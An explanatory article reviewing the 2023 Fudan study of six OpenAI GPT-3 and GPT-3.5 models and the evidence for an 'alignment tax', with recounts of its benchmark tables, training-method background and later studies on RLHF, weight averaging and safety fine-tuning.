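# Uneven progress from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5: the 2023 Fudan study and its evidence for an alignment tax

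## The models and the idea of an alignment tax, 2020 to early 2023

In March 2023 Junjie Ye and colleagues at Fudan University tested six OpenAI language models, from the original GPT-3 to the one behind ChatGPT, on nine kinds of language-understanding task. They reported that the later models were not better at everything, and that training on human feedback had made answers more human-like while weakening some of the models' problem-solving. Other researchers cite the study as evidence for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability on other tasks that comes from training a model to behave as people want.

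How well the study supports that reading depends a good deal on how OpenAI trained each of the six models, and OpenAI documented only part of that training.

### Base models, fine-tuning and human feedback

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from a broad sample of the internet and continues any prompt it is given. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models. When they asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, presumably because writing exercises on the web tend to come in lists.

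To get useful work from a base model, people therefore wrote prompts whose natural continuation was the answer. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no worked examples, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" followed by the review. A few-shot prompt puts some solved cases, such as three reviews with their labels, before the unlabelled one. The solved cases show both the task and the form the answer should take, which matters when testers compare models.

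Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. OpenAI's contractors wrote many of these examples. One prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using it. A contractor wrote one about a lucky encounter, and training on it made the model more likely to write similar answers. InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts.

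Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores for its answers instead of example answers to copy. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, so a ranking of four gave six pairwise comparisons. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those comparisons. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other (a lead of 1 means roughly a 73 percent chance). The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that scored high. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). "Proximal" refers to its small steps. PPO gives an update no further credit for changing the probability of a piece of text beyond a set limit, which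 was about 20 percent in OpenAI's runs.

A model in supervised fine-tuning copies a fixed set of texts, while a model in RLHF learns from its own output. OpenAI also had a method that borrows from both, called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". It is supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that human raters scored 7 out of 7. People choose the examples, but the method uses no reward model or reinforcement learning.

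### The six models

In late 2022, OpenAI published a web page, its model index for researchers, showing how most of the models were related. It later added gpt-3.5-turbo to the page.

| Model | Built on | Training, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | Base model (GPT-3, 175 billion parameters) |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | Not disclosed | Base model (GPT-3.5, text and code) |
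| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | "Improvement on" text-davinci-002 | PPO |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | "Improvement on" text-davinci-003 | "Optimized for chat" |

OpenAI's index was clearest about text-davinci-002, for which it gave both a parent model and a training method. It described text-davinci-003 only as an "improvement on" text-davinci-002, which leaves open whether OpenAI continued from that model's weights or went back to the base model and trained it differently. OpenAI also warned that it generally used the best data available at the time, so two models trained with the same method could have different training data. The index gave no method for gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT, the product this model served, with RLHF, but it published neither the data nor the steps between text-davinci-003 and the chat model.

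The step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 is the vaguest. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the newer series on a blend of text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021, but it did not disclose the size of code-davinci-002, the share of code in the blend, or whether training had started afresh or continued from GPT-3. For most of 2022, outsiders did not know about this step, and users of text-davinci-002 reasonably took it for a better-trained GPT-3. The name GPT-3.5 became public only around the launch of ChatGPT at the end of November. *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*, a news report from that week, described the series as "previously-unannounced".

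This limits what a comparison of scores can establish. The base model and the fine-tuning both changed between davinci and text-davinci-003, so a difference in their scores could come from either or both. Comparing text-davinci-002 with its parent, code-davinci-002, isolates the effect of fine-tuning fairly well, but that fine-tuning is FeedME rather than PPO. Only the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 introduces PPO, and the starting point and data for that step are uncertain.

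### How text-davinci-002 passed for an RLHF model

Many people who used text-davinci-002 in 2022 believed that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. The belief was understandable. In January, OpenAI had made the InstructGPT models the default on its paid service, and its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), explained RLHF at length and presented it as the core technique. Few readers seem to have given any weight to a footnote, which said that the models available to customers came from a "similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI would describe in a later publication.

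A widely read post on the forum LessWrong blamed RLHF, in its title, for text-davinci-002's tendency to keep producing the same few outputs. In November 2022 its author published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after hearing from several credible sources that the model had not been trained with RLHF. The author had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over some months, and nobody had disputed that RLHF was used. OpenAI's model index then confirmed the correction, listing text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under FeedME and text-davinci-003 under PPO.

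Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team during the InstructGPT work, said in reply to a question that the top-rated answers in the FeedME data came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 may have learned RLHF behavior by imitating them. This means text-davinci-002 is not quite an RLHF-free control for text-davinci-003.

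### What "alignment tax" means

The earliest use of "alignment tax" quoted in Wiktionary is from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later co-authored the InstructGPT paper. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The EA Forum's reading list on the alignment tax includes a 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that aligning a very capable AI adds significant development time.

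In this literature, the tax is anything extra that developers spend or give up to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developer time, extra computing and lost performance. Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: get developers to accept it, or find methods that reduce it.

Language model researchers narrowed the term to lost performance, which is the easiest part to measure. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues tested whether simple alignment methods caused such a loss, chiefly a prompt that steers a model towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. They reported that "larger models do not incur significant alignment taxes". Prompting was a mild test because, unlike RLHF, it does not change the model's weights.

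### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on prompts from OpenAI's customers, then tested them on public datasets unrelated to that training. These were research models, and none of the six models in the Fudan study is known to be among them.

By the standard they were built for, the models did very well: contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. But the first PPO runs lowered scores on several public datasets. To counter this, the team added a term to the training objective, which PPO tries to make as large as possible:

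$$
\text{objective}(\phi)=E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]
$$

Here φ stands for the weights under training and E for an average. In the first average, x is a prompt and y is the answer the model generates, and the subscript D marks the source of these pairs. r_θ(x,y) is the reward model's grade, and θ stands for that model's weights, which are fixed.

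The fraction compares the probability that the model in training, π^RL, gives to the answer with the probability under π^SFT, the supervised fine-tuned model from which PPO started. The average of its logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from π^SFT. The coefficient β, set to 0.02, sets the size of the penalty for drift. If the model makes an answer ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.046 units of reward. The penalty is meant to stop the model from raising its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

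The last average is the added term. In it, x is a passage from D_pretrain, the text GPT-3 was originally trained on, and the term grows when the model still predicts such passages well. The coefficient γ sets the term's weight. Ouyang and colleagues called the models "PPO" when γ was 0 and "PPO-ptx" when they mixed in pretraining text, with γ at 27.8. In the paper, "InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx.

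The appendix gives these scores for the largest models:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
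| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

SQuADv2 contains questions about passages, including some that cannot be answered from the text. DROP questions also require some counting or arithmetic, such as finding the second-largest age group in a list of percentages. Both are scored with F1, which gives credit for partial overlap with the reference answer. Translation is scored with BLEU, which also measures overlap with a reference. In HellaSwag, the model chooses among possible continuations of a paragraph, and the score is the percentage of correct choices.

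Plain PPO lowered scores by more than 20 points on zero-shot SQuADv2 and by nearly 15 on translation. Few-shot prompting did not fix this. But on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, zero-shot accuracy rose from 56.3 to 70.4 percent.

PPO-ptx recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it still scored lower than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. At this size, the SQuADv2 gap appears only zero-shot, and the two models are level when the prompt includes examples.

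Zero-shot DROP is the odd case. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the score from 27.53 to 15.79, and mixing in pretraining data during reinforcement learning hardly helped. Yet with examples in the prompt, the supervised model slightly beat GPT-3. The zero-shot decline seems to reflect a change in how the model words its answers without examples to show the format, more than a loss of reading ability, because F1 penalizes extra words. The scores alone can't confirm this. Comparing columns in the table also doesn't reliably show which training stage caused a loss, because the supervised model in the table went through its examples 16 times, while the model PPO started from went through them twice, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in.

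The team also tried a simpler remedy, a heavier KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and measured drift from the original GPT-3. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. A pretraining weight of 20 or more restored both scores at that size, but when the team trained for twice as long, the scores fell from above the GPT-3 level to slightly below it.

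Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their results were "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". They cared about the size of the tax because developers might not adopt a method that makes models worse at things people want, which could leave very capable future systems unaligned. The tax in computation was also small. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took under 2 percent of the computation used for GPT-3, although mixing in pretraining data roughly doubled the length of the PPO runs. OpenAI went further in its announcement and told customers that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the DROP and translation scores.

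It is unknown whether text-davinci-003 had the same repair. OpenAI wrote in its index that its PPO models, including text-davinci-003, were trained much like those in the paper, but did not mention the pretraining mix. An early comparison with text-davinci-002, *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, came from Scale, a data-labelling company that had supplied human feedback for the new model and so had an interest in its success. Both models sorted 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 did slightly worse, classifying 87.2 percent correctly against 91.6 percent for text-davinci-002, a gap of 11 reviews. With no examples, it scored more than 30 percent higher than text-davinci-002.

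## What the study's tables show about losses from alignment training

In the abstract of the Fudan study, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) blamed uneven progress mainly on RLHF. But their example of an "alignment tax" is the FeedME step, from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002. RLHF came one step later, with text-davinci-003, and the two steps had quite different results.

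### Gains and losses at each step

The study covers 21 datasets. An appendix gives a single zero-shot score for each model on each dataset. The main tables give averages over three wordings of the prompt, both zero-shot and with examples. A recount of all three sets of scores comes out like this:

| Step | Training added | Zero-shot, single score | Zero-shot, three-prompt average | Three-shot, three-prompt average | Median three-shot change |
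|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 10 up, 10 down, 1 unusable | 12 up, 8 down, 1 unusable | 5 up, 16 down | −5.5 points |
| text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 | PPO | 14 up, 7 down | 14 up, 7 down | 16 up, 5 down | +3.0 points |
| text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat optimization | 7 up, 14 down | 8 up, 13 down | 8 up, 13 down | −3.1 points |

"Unusable" means that the testers could not score the newer model because too many of its answers were in the wrong format. The zero-shot losses in the last row include two such cases. The zero-shot gains in the middle row include one dataset where text-davinci-003 had a score and text-davinci-002 did not.

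A split of 14 to 7 is weak evidence by itself, since 21 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 5 comes up about 3 times in 100. Even that figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the datasets are not independent. Six of them test named-entity recognition (finding names of people, places and so on), and a prompt format that suits one model could raise its scores on all six.

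At the FeedME step, the loss appears when the prompt includes examples, as Ye and colleagues noted, while the zero-shot scores show no general loss. With three examples, code-davinci-002 scores highest of the five models other than davinci on 10 of the 21 datasets. On laptop reviews, where the model judges the sentiment towards one feature of the product, accuracy drops from 97.0 percent for code-davinci-002 to 85.4 percent for text-davinci-002. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, it drops from 84.5 to 72.7 percent.

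Most scores then rise at the PPO step. From code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, again with three examples, scores rise on 10 datasets and fall on 11. So the RLHF model is about level with the base model, while the model OpenAI made without reinforcement learning is behind both. This is nearly the opposite of what the abstract suggests.

### Sentiment and sentence matching after RLHF

Ye and colleagues made one specific claim about the PPO step: text-davinci-003 is worse than text-davinci-002 at sentiment classification and semantic matching. Three datasets are relevant. IMDB has film reviews to label positive or negative, QQP has pairs of questions that may be duplicates, and MRPC has pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases. Each cell gives text-davinci-002's accuracy, then text-davinci-003's.

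| Dataset | Zero-shot, single score | Zero-shot, average | One-shot, average | Three-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.6 → 91.8 | 92.0 → 91.5 | 89.5 → 91.7 | 87.3 → 85.7 |
| QQP | 69.5 → 81.2 | 63.0 → 81.0 | 77.7 → 80.9 | 80.3 → 83.0 |
| MRPC | 75.2 → 74.5 | 72.7 → 70.2 | 69.6 → 69.5 | 72.7 → 68.5 |

The QQP results contradict the claim in every column, and the IMDB scores change slightly in both directions. Only the MRPC results support the claim, and the largest drop there is 4.2 points. By comparison, text-davinci-003's three-shot scores on MRPC had a standard deviation of 10.3 points across the three prompts.

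An earlier paper by the same group likely explains the three-shot drop on IMDB. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found that the model often answered "neutral" when the prompt allowed only positive or negative, and did so more as the number of examples grew. They suspected that its fine-tuning data had included sentiment tasks with three labels. If so, part of the drop comes from the model using a label the prompt didn't allow, rather than from a worse ability to classify the reviews.

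The group also tested the models on altered versions of the texts, which it produced with a toolkit called TextFlint. The scores on these seem to support the claim better, but at least one large gap shrinks when the original texts are counted too. One alteration swaps a word for its opposite, so that two matching questions no longer match. On the altered QQP pairs, with three examples, text-davinci-002 scores 75.3 percent and text-davinci-003 only 56.2. On the same pairs before the swap, text-davinci-003 leads by 71.5 to 57.5. All the original pairs match and none of the altered ones do, so a model that leans towards answering "different" will do badly on the first set and well on the second. Averaged over the two sets, text-davinci-002 scores 66.4 and text-davinci-003 scores 63.8.

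### Sampling error

Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset, and text-davinci-002 on 1,000, or on the whole dataset where it was smaller. For a test scored by accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two models is

$$
\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}
$$

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. On IMDB, code-davinci-002 has a single zero-shot score of 94.0 and text-davinci-002 has 90.6. With 100 and 1,000 items the standard error is 2.5 points, so the 3.4-point gap is 1.3 standard errors, well within chance. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the scores are 57.0 and 38.1. The standard error there is 5.2 points and the gap is 3.6 times as large, so chance is a poor explanation.

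Six of the ten zero-shot losses at this step are on tests scored by accuracy, and of those six only the loss on SNLI exceeds two standard errors. Even that loss depends on the prompt and the number of examples. The gap halves, to 56.7 against 47.4, when scores are averaged over three prompts, and narrows to 74.7 against 72.4 with three examples. The three-shot losses on laptop reviews and MRPC are better supported, at three standard errors or more.

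Chen and colleagues explain that the plus-or-minus figures in the tables are standard deviations over the three prompts. They measure how much the score varies with the prompt's wording, but leave out the error that comes from the choice of test items. If the 100 items happen to be easy, all three prompts score high and the spread stays small. On restaurant reviews, code-davinci-002 scores 98.00±0.00 with three examples, although a score of 98 percent on 100 items has a standard error of 1.4 points.

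A more worrying problem is that both base models, davinci and code-davinci-002, were tested on 100 items, while all four fine-tuned models were tested on 1,000 or the full dataset. Comparing base models with fine-tuned ones therefore also means comparing small samples with large ones, and the team does not explain in its description of the set-up how it picked the 100 items. On restaurant reviews with three examples, the base models score 99 and 98, while the fine-tuned models range from 89.5 to 94.6. Davinci's high score is surprising because it scored 34 percent on an inference test with three possible labels, which is about what guessing would give. The 100 restaurant reviews may have been easier than the rest.

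The study's limitations section says that OpenAI restricted the rate of requests and that partial sampling "does not affect the overall trend analysis". This is right for the step to gpt-3.5-turbo, because both models were tested on the full data, and nearly right for the PPO step, where the smaller sample usually had 1,000 items. The claim is weakest for the FeedME step, which the study uses as its example of an alignment tax. Random errors would partly cancel over 21 datasets, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores on 16 of them, but the errors would not cancel if the base model had been given easier items. Scoring text-davinci-002 on the same 100 items would have settled the question with little extra work.

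### When the format of an answer looks like lost ability

SQuAD1.1 consists of questions about passages, each with a short reference answer for scoring a model's reply. The team used one of these questions as a worked example in its prompts: "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" The reference answer is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". Suppose a model correctly replies "Mary appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858". Its exact match score is zero because the reply contains extra words. Three of its eight words make up the whole reference answer, so its F1 score is 2 × 3 / (8 + 3), or 0.55.

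With no examples in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 55 on F1 and 28 on exact match. One example raised F1 to 80, and three raised it to 81 and exact match to 64. Ye and colleagues explain that the chat model tends to write complete sentences, and the examples show that a word or phrase is enough.

The apparent effect of the PPO step also depends on whether the prompt includes examples. Zero-shot F1 on SQuAD1.1 falls from 78.6 for text-davinci-002 to 66.8 for text-davinci-003, which looks like a serious loss from RLHF. With three examples in the prompt, F1 rises from 82.7 to 89.6 between the same two models.

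Formatting problems also lower base models' scores, which exaggerates the gains from fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues found that removing the word "Answer" from the end of a prompt cut davinci's readable outputs on MRPC from 100 percent to none. On QQP, text-davinci-002 leads code-davinci-002 by 25 points zero-shot but by only about 1 point with three examples. On WSJ, where the model labels each word of a newspaper sentence as a noun, verb and so on, text-davinci-002 leads by 24 points zero-shot but trails by 6 with three examples. Three-shot scores are therefore the fairer test of what a model can do, though many users ask questions without examples and will notice the zero-shot behaviour more.

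The group's two papers also report conflicting scores for pronoun puzzles with the genders swapped. Chen and colleagues found that scores fell from 48.0 for text-davinci-001 to 37.0 for text-davinci-003, and suggested that the more capable model had "lost some careful judgment". Ye and colleagues reported 52.0 and 63.0 for the same models. Each new figure is 100 minus the old one, and the other zero-shot and few-shot scores for this test follow the same pattern. Ye and colleagues did not explain the change, but the test has two choices, so reversed answer labels in the first paper would produce this pattern and make a gain look like a loss.

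### Losses that format does not explain

Some gaps remain when the prompt has examples. On SQuAD1.1 with three examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scores 9 points below text-davinci-003 on F1 and 14 below on exact match. It also scores lower on SQuAD2.0 (79.7 against 88.9), on word labelling in WSJ (77.2 against 83.7) and on TACRED, a test of identifying how two people or things in a sentence are related (16.2 against 22.0).

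Wordiness may still account for part of the SQuAD gap. The difference between a model's F1 and exact-match scores gives a rough idea of how often its answers are partly right or contain extra words, and it is 17 points for gpt-3.5-turbo and 12 for text-davinci-003. Wordiness is a weaker explanation for the results on altered questions, because it should lower F1 by about the same amount on the original and altered versions. The F1 gap between the two models grows to 15 points when TextFlint translates the questions into another language and back, and to 28 when it replaces words with ones predicted by a language model. A chat model might be more inclined to query a garbled question than to answer it, which would also lower its score, but the paper has no breakdown of the errors.

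The best evidence of a real loss at the FeedME step is that the fine-tuned model, text-davinci-002, can get worse when given more examples, while the base model, code-davinci-002, improves. On ACE 2005, a named-entity dataset, going from one example to three raises the base model's score from 53.7 to 67.5 and lowers the fine-tuned model's from 45.8 to 35.7. On a Chinese word-labelling test, the base model's score rises from 75.2 to 79.1 and the fine-tuned model's falls from 56.3 to 51.8. An easy sample could raise the base model's scores, but it would not make the fine-tuned model decline as examples are added.

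Ye and colleagues similarly suggested that training a model to follow instructions may weaken its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. They proposed this for IMDB, where it fits the results badly. They wrote that code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-001 did best overall there with examples, but text-davinci-001 is a fine-tuned model, and code-davinci-002 has the lowest three-shot score of the five, at 84.7. On ACE 2005, the idea fits text-davinci-002 much better, but it doesn't fit text-davinci-003, whose score rises from 43.4 to 54.1 with more examples.

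### Scores that disagree

Code-davinci-002 scores 94.0 on zero-shot IMDB in the appendix, the highest of all six models, but 88.7 in the main table, the lowest of the five models there. The discrepancy is probably not an error, because the appendix seems to use only one prompt per dataset. The main table gives 88.67±7.57, and scores of 94, 92 and 80 on three prompts would produce exactly that average and spread. Using the appendix scores instead of the main table's reverses the direction of change at the FeedME step on four of the 21 datasets, including IMDB and SQuAD1.1.

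The same explanation can't account for the two WSJ scores given for text-davinci-003, which are 88.45 in the appendix and 75.02±2.59 in the main table. With that average and spread, no single prompt could have scored above about 79. Chen and colleagues reported scores near 88 for a one-shot run that used the dataset's own abbreviations for the labels, so the appendix figure may have come from that run. Text-davinci-003 scores higher than text-davinci-002 on WSJ with either figure.

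The three-shot results of code-davinci-002 on SQuAD1.1 contain what looks like a copying error, because the F1 and exact-match rows are identical in all ten columns, down to the second decimal of each spread. The two scores can be equal only if the model never gets partial credit, and on SQuAD2.0 the same model has an F1 of 92.9 and an exact match of 85.7. Ye and colleagues wrote that it beats the other models by "ten to twenty points" at reading comprehension with three examples. On SQuAD1.1, that lead depends on the duplicated row, since text-davinci-003 has the higher F1, 89.6 to 86.6.

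### Why the scores do not identify a cause

Even if every difference were real, it would be hard to say which part of the training produced it. Ye and colleagues suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo may be a smaller model than text-davinci-003, in which case its losses could come from its size rather than from alignment. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor which tasks were in the fine-tuning data, and the researchers acknowledge that including a type of task in that data may strongly affect the scores on it. A model trained on many inference questions would do well on SNLI whether OpenAI used FeedME or PPO.

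This applies to gains as well. Because the data and starting point of text-davinci-003 are uncertain, the 16 gains out of 21 do not show that PPO helps, but they do make it hard to use this step as evidence that RLHF did harm. The authors' explanation for the modest effect, that RLHF adds little knowledge that would help a model understand a task, is reasonable, but the study did not test it.

The FeedME step is the easiest to interpret, but it is also the one with the 100-item samples. The older FeedME step, from davinci to text-davinci-001, also suggests a loss in the three-example tests. Scores rose on 8 datasets and fell on 11, and 2 were unusable, but this comparison has the same mismatch in sample size. Together, the two steps make it plausible that this kind of supervised fine-tuning reduced the models' ability to learn from examples. A firmer answer would require testing models on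 the same items, using models that share a base and differ in only one stage of training.

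## Later tests of the same question, 2022 to 2026

The drop from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002 also appears in tests much larger than the Fudan team's 100-item samples. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) compiled scores for the GPT-3.5 models on several reasoning tests. The prompts contained solved examples with the reasoning written out, which leads a model to reason in steps before it answers (a "chain of thought").

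| Test | code-davinci-002 (base) | text-davinci-002 (FeedME) | text-davinci-003 (PPO) | gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.6 | 55.4 | – | 74.9 |
| MMLU | 64.5 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 73.7 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 70.1 |

GSM8K contains school maths word problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has about 6,500 language and logic problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

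All three scores fall at the FeedME step. The two scores available for text-davinci-003 rise at the PPO step, which leaves it level with the base model on MMLU and 3 points behind on BIG-Bench Hard. The Fudan results with three examples show much the same pattern on different tasks. If the testers used all of BIG-Bench Hard, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so sampling error can't explain a drop of 6.5 points. Wordy answers are also unlikely to explain it, because only the final answer counted.

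The chat model does better here than in the Fudan study, with a gain on MMLU and almost no change on BIG-Bench Hard. But this comparison is looser, because Fu and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo themselves on these three tests and took the other models' scores from earlier papers.

They also drew a more favourable lesson about RLHF. Most of the leading models on their list had gone through it, which they took as strong evidence that it works. But those models also differ in size and training data, and the two highest scores on BIG-Bench Hard belong to base models, Google's PaLM-2 and code-davinci-002. (GPT-4 has no score on that test.)

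### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published a comparison of the model before and after RLHF, which is missing for GPT-3.5. An appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives both versions' scores on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from law-school admission to sommelier theory. The average was 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after. OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

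Scores on individual exams changed a good deal. Thirteen rose and 15 fell, with chemistry up by 13.4 points and microeconomics down by 13.3. Some of the exams are short, so a gain of 12 points on the AMC 12, a school maths contest, amounts to three questions out of 25. If the 28 differences are treated as a sample, the average change has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The scores are therefore compatible with a true average loss of around 2 points, but not with one as large as the losses at the FeedME step.

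The prompts again contained worked examples, so the result doesn't show how the two models compare without examples. OpenAI left the written-answer questions out of the comparison because its method of asking them probably favoured the instruction-following model.

### Training an open model and measuring the loss

OpenAI withdrew the davinci models from its API on January 4, 2024, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the study. They also cannot run the check it lacked, which was to give text-davinci-002 the 100 items that code-davinci-002 answered. Open models allow a cleaner experiment because anyone can download their weights, so researchers can do the training themselves.

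In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model with 3 billion parameters, on shared chatbot conversations, then ran RLHF with data on helpful and harmless answers. They defined the tax as any drop in score from the fine-tuned model to the RLHF model. They measured it on common-sense questions, French-to-English translation and reading comprehension, including SQuAD and DROP, two tests on which InstructGPT's scores had fallen.

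Their main RLHF method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model learns to imitate it before the cycle repeats. In its use of imitation, this method is closer to FeedME than to PPO, but a reward model replaces the human raters. The team also tested PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

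Translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse as training went on and the reward rose. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so the same training run could show a gain or a loss on those questions depending on when it stopped. Format may partly explain the difference between the tests, since wordy answers lower the translation and reading scores but not the common-sense scores, which count correct choices.

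The remedy that worked best was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

$$
\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta
$$

Here θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after RLHF, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If RLHF moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.60, an α of 0.5 puts it at 0.40. Averaging gives up some reward, so the trade-off remains. But for a given reward, the averaged models kept more of their other abilities than models trained with nearly any other method the team tried. Those methods included stopping training early, penalizing changes to the weights, and LoRA, which confines the changes to a small set of added parameters.

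Averaging also beat replaying pretraining text, the idea behind the InstructGPT fix, on two of three benchmarks. This held even when Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much text as there was RLHF data. They suggest that replay did poorly because the replayed text was only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining text.

The team attributes the success of averaging to features that different tasks share, especially in the network's lower layers, which handle tasks such as representing words. Two versions of a layer may rely on different features for the same job, and an average can draw on both, so it fails less often when one feature is unreliable. Consistent with this, averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the test scores. The team then gave each block of layers its own α, which improved the trade-off further and also worked on a larger model, Mistral-7B.

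Lin and colleagues write that earlier studies had already found an alignment tax, and cite the GPT-4 report and the 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues among them. Neither is good evidence of a tax on test scores, since GPT-4's exam average did not fall and Askell and colleagues found no significant tax in larger models.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Some of the largest reported losses come from supervised safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. This training had made the models better at maths and science but more willing to answer harmful questions. To restore the refusals, the team fine-tuned the models in five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safer responses.

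They compared two sets of examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed thought before a plain refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought. The table gives the results for the s1.1-32B model, in percent.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
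| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

AIME and MATH-500 contain competition maths, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also lowered the average reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7.1 points, but almost a third of the answers were still harmful.

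The gap between the two datasets suggests that much of the loss comes from the form of the examples. A model trained on a thousand short, identical thoughts may learn to think briefly about everything, including maths. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but they could have by training a copy of the model on harmless questions with equally short thoughts.

The trade-off also varied by model. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by only 1 point, while harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, with harmful answers at 29.5 percent before and 30.5 percent after.

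### Supervised and reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning more directly than was possible with the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers trained copies of one base checkpoint, some by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, then tested them all on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. Two versions of supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged.

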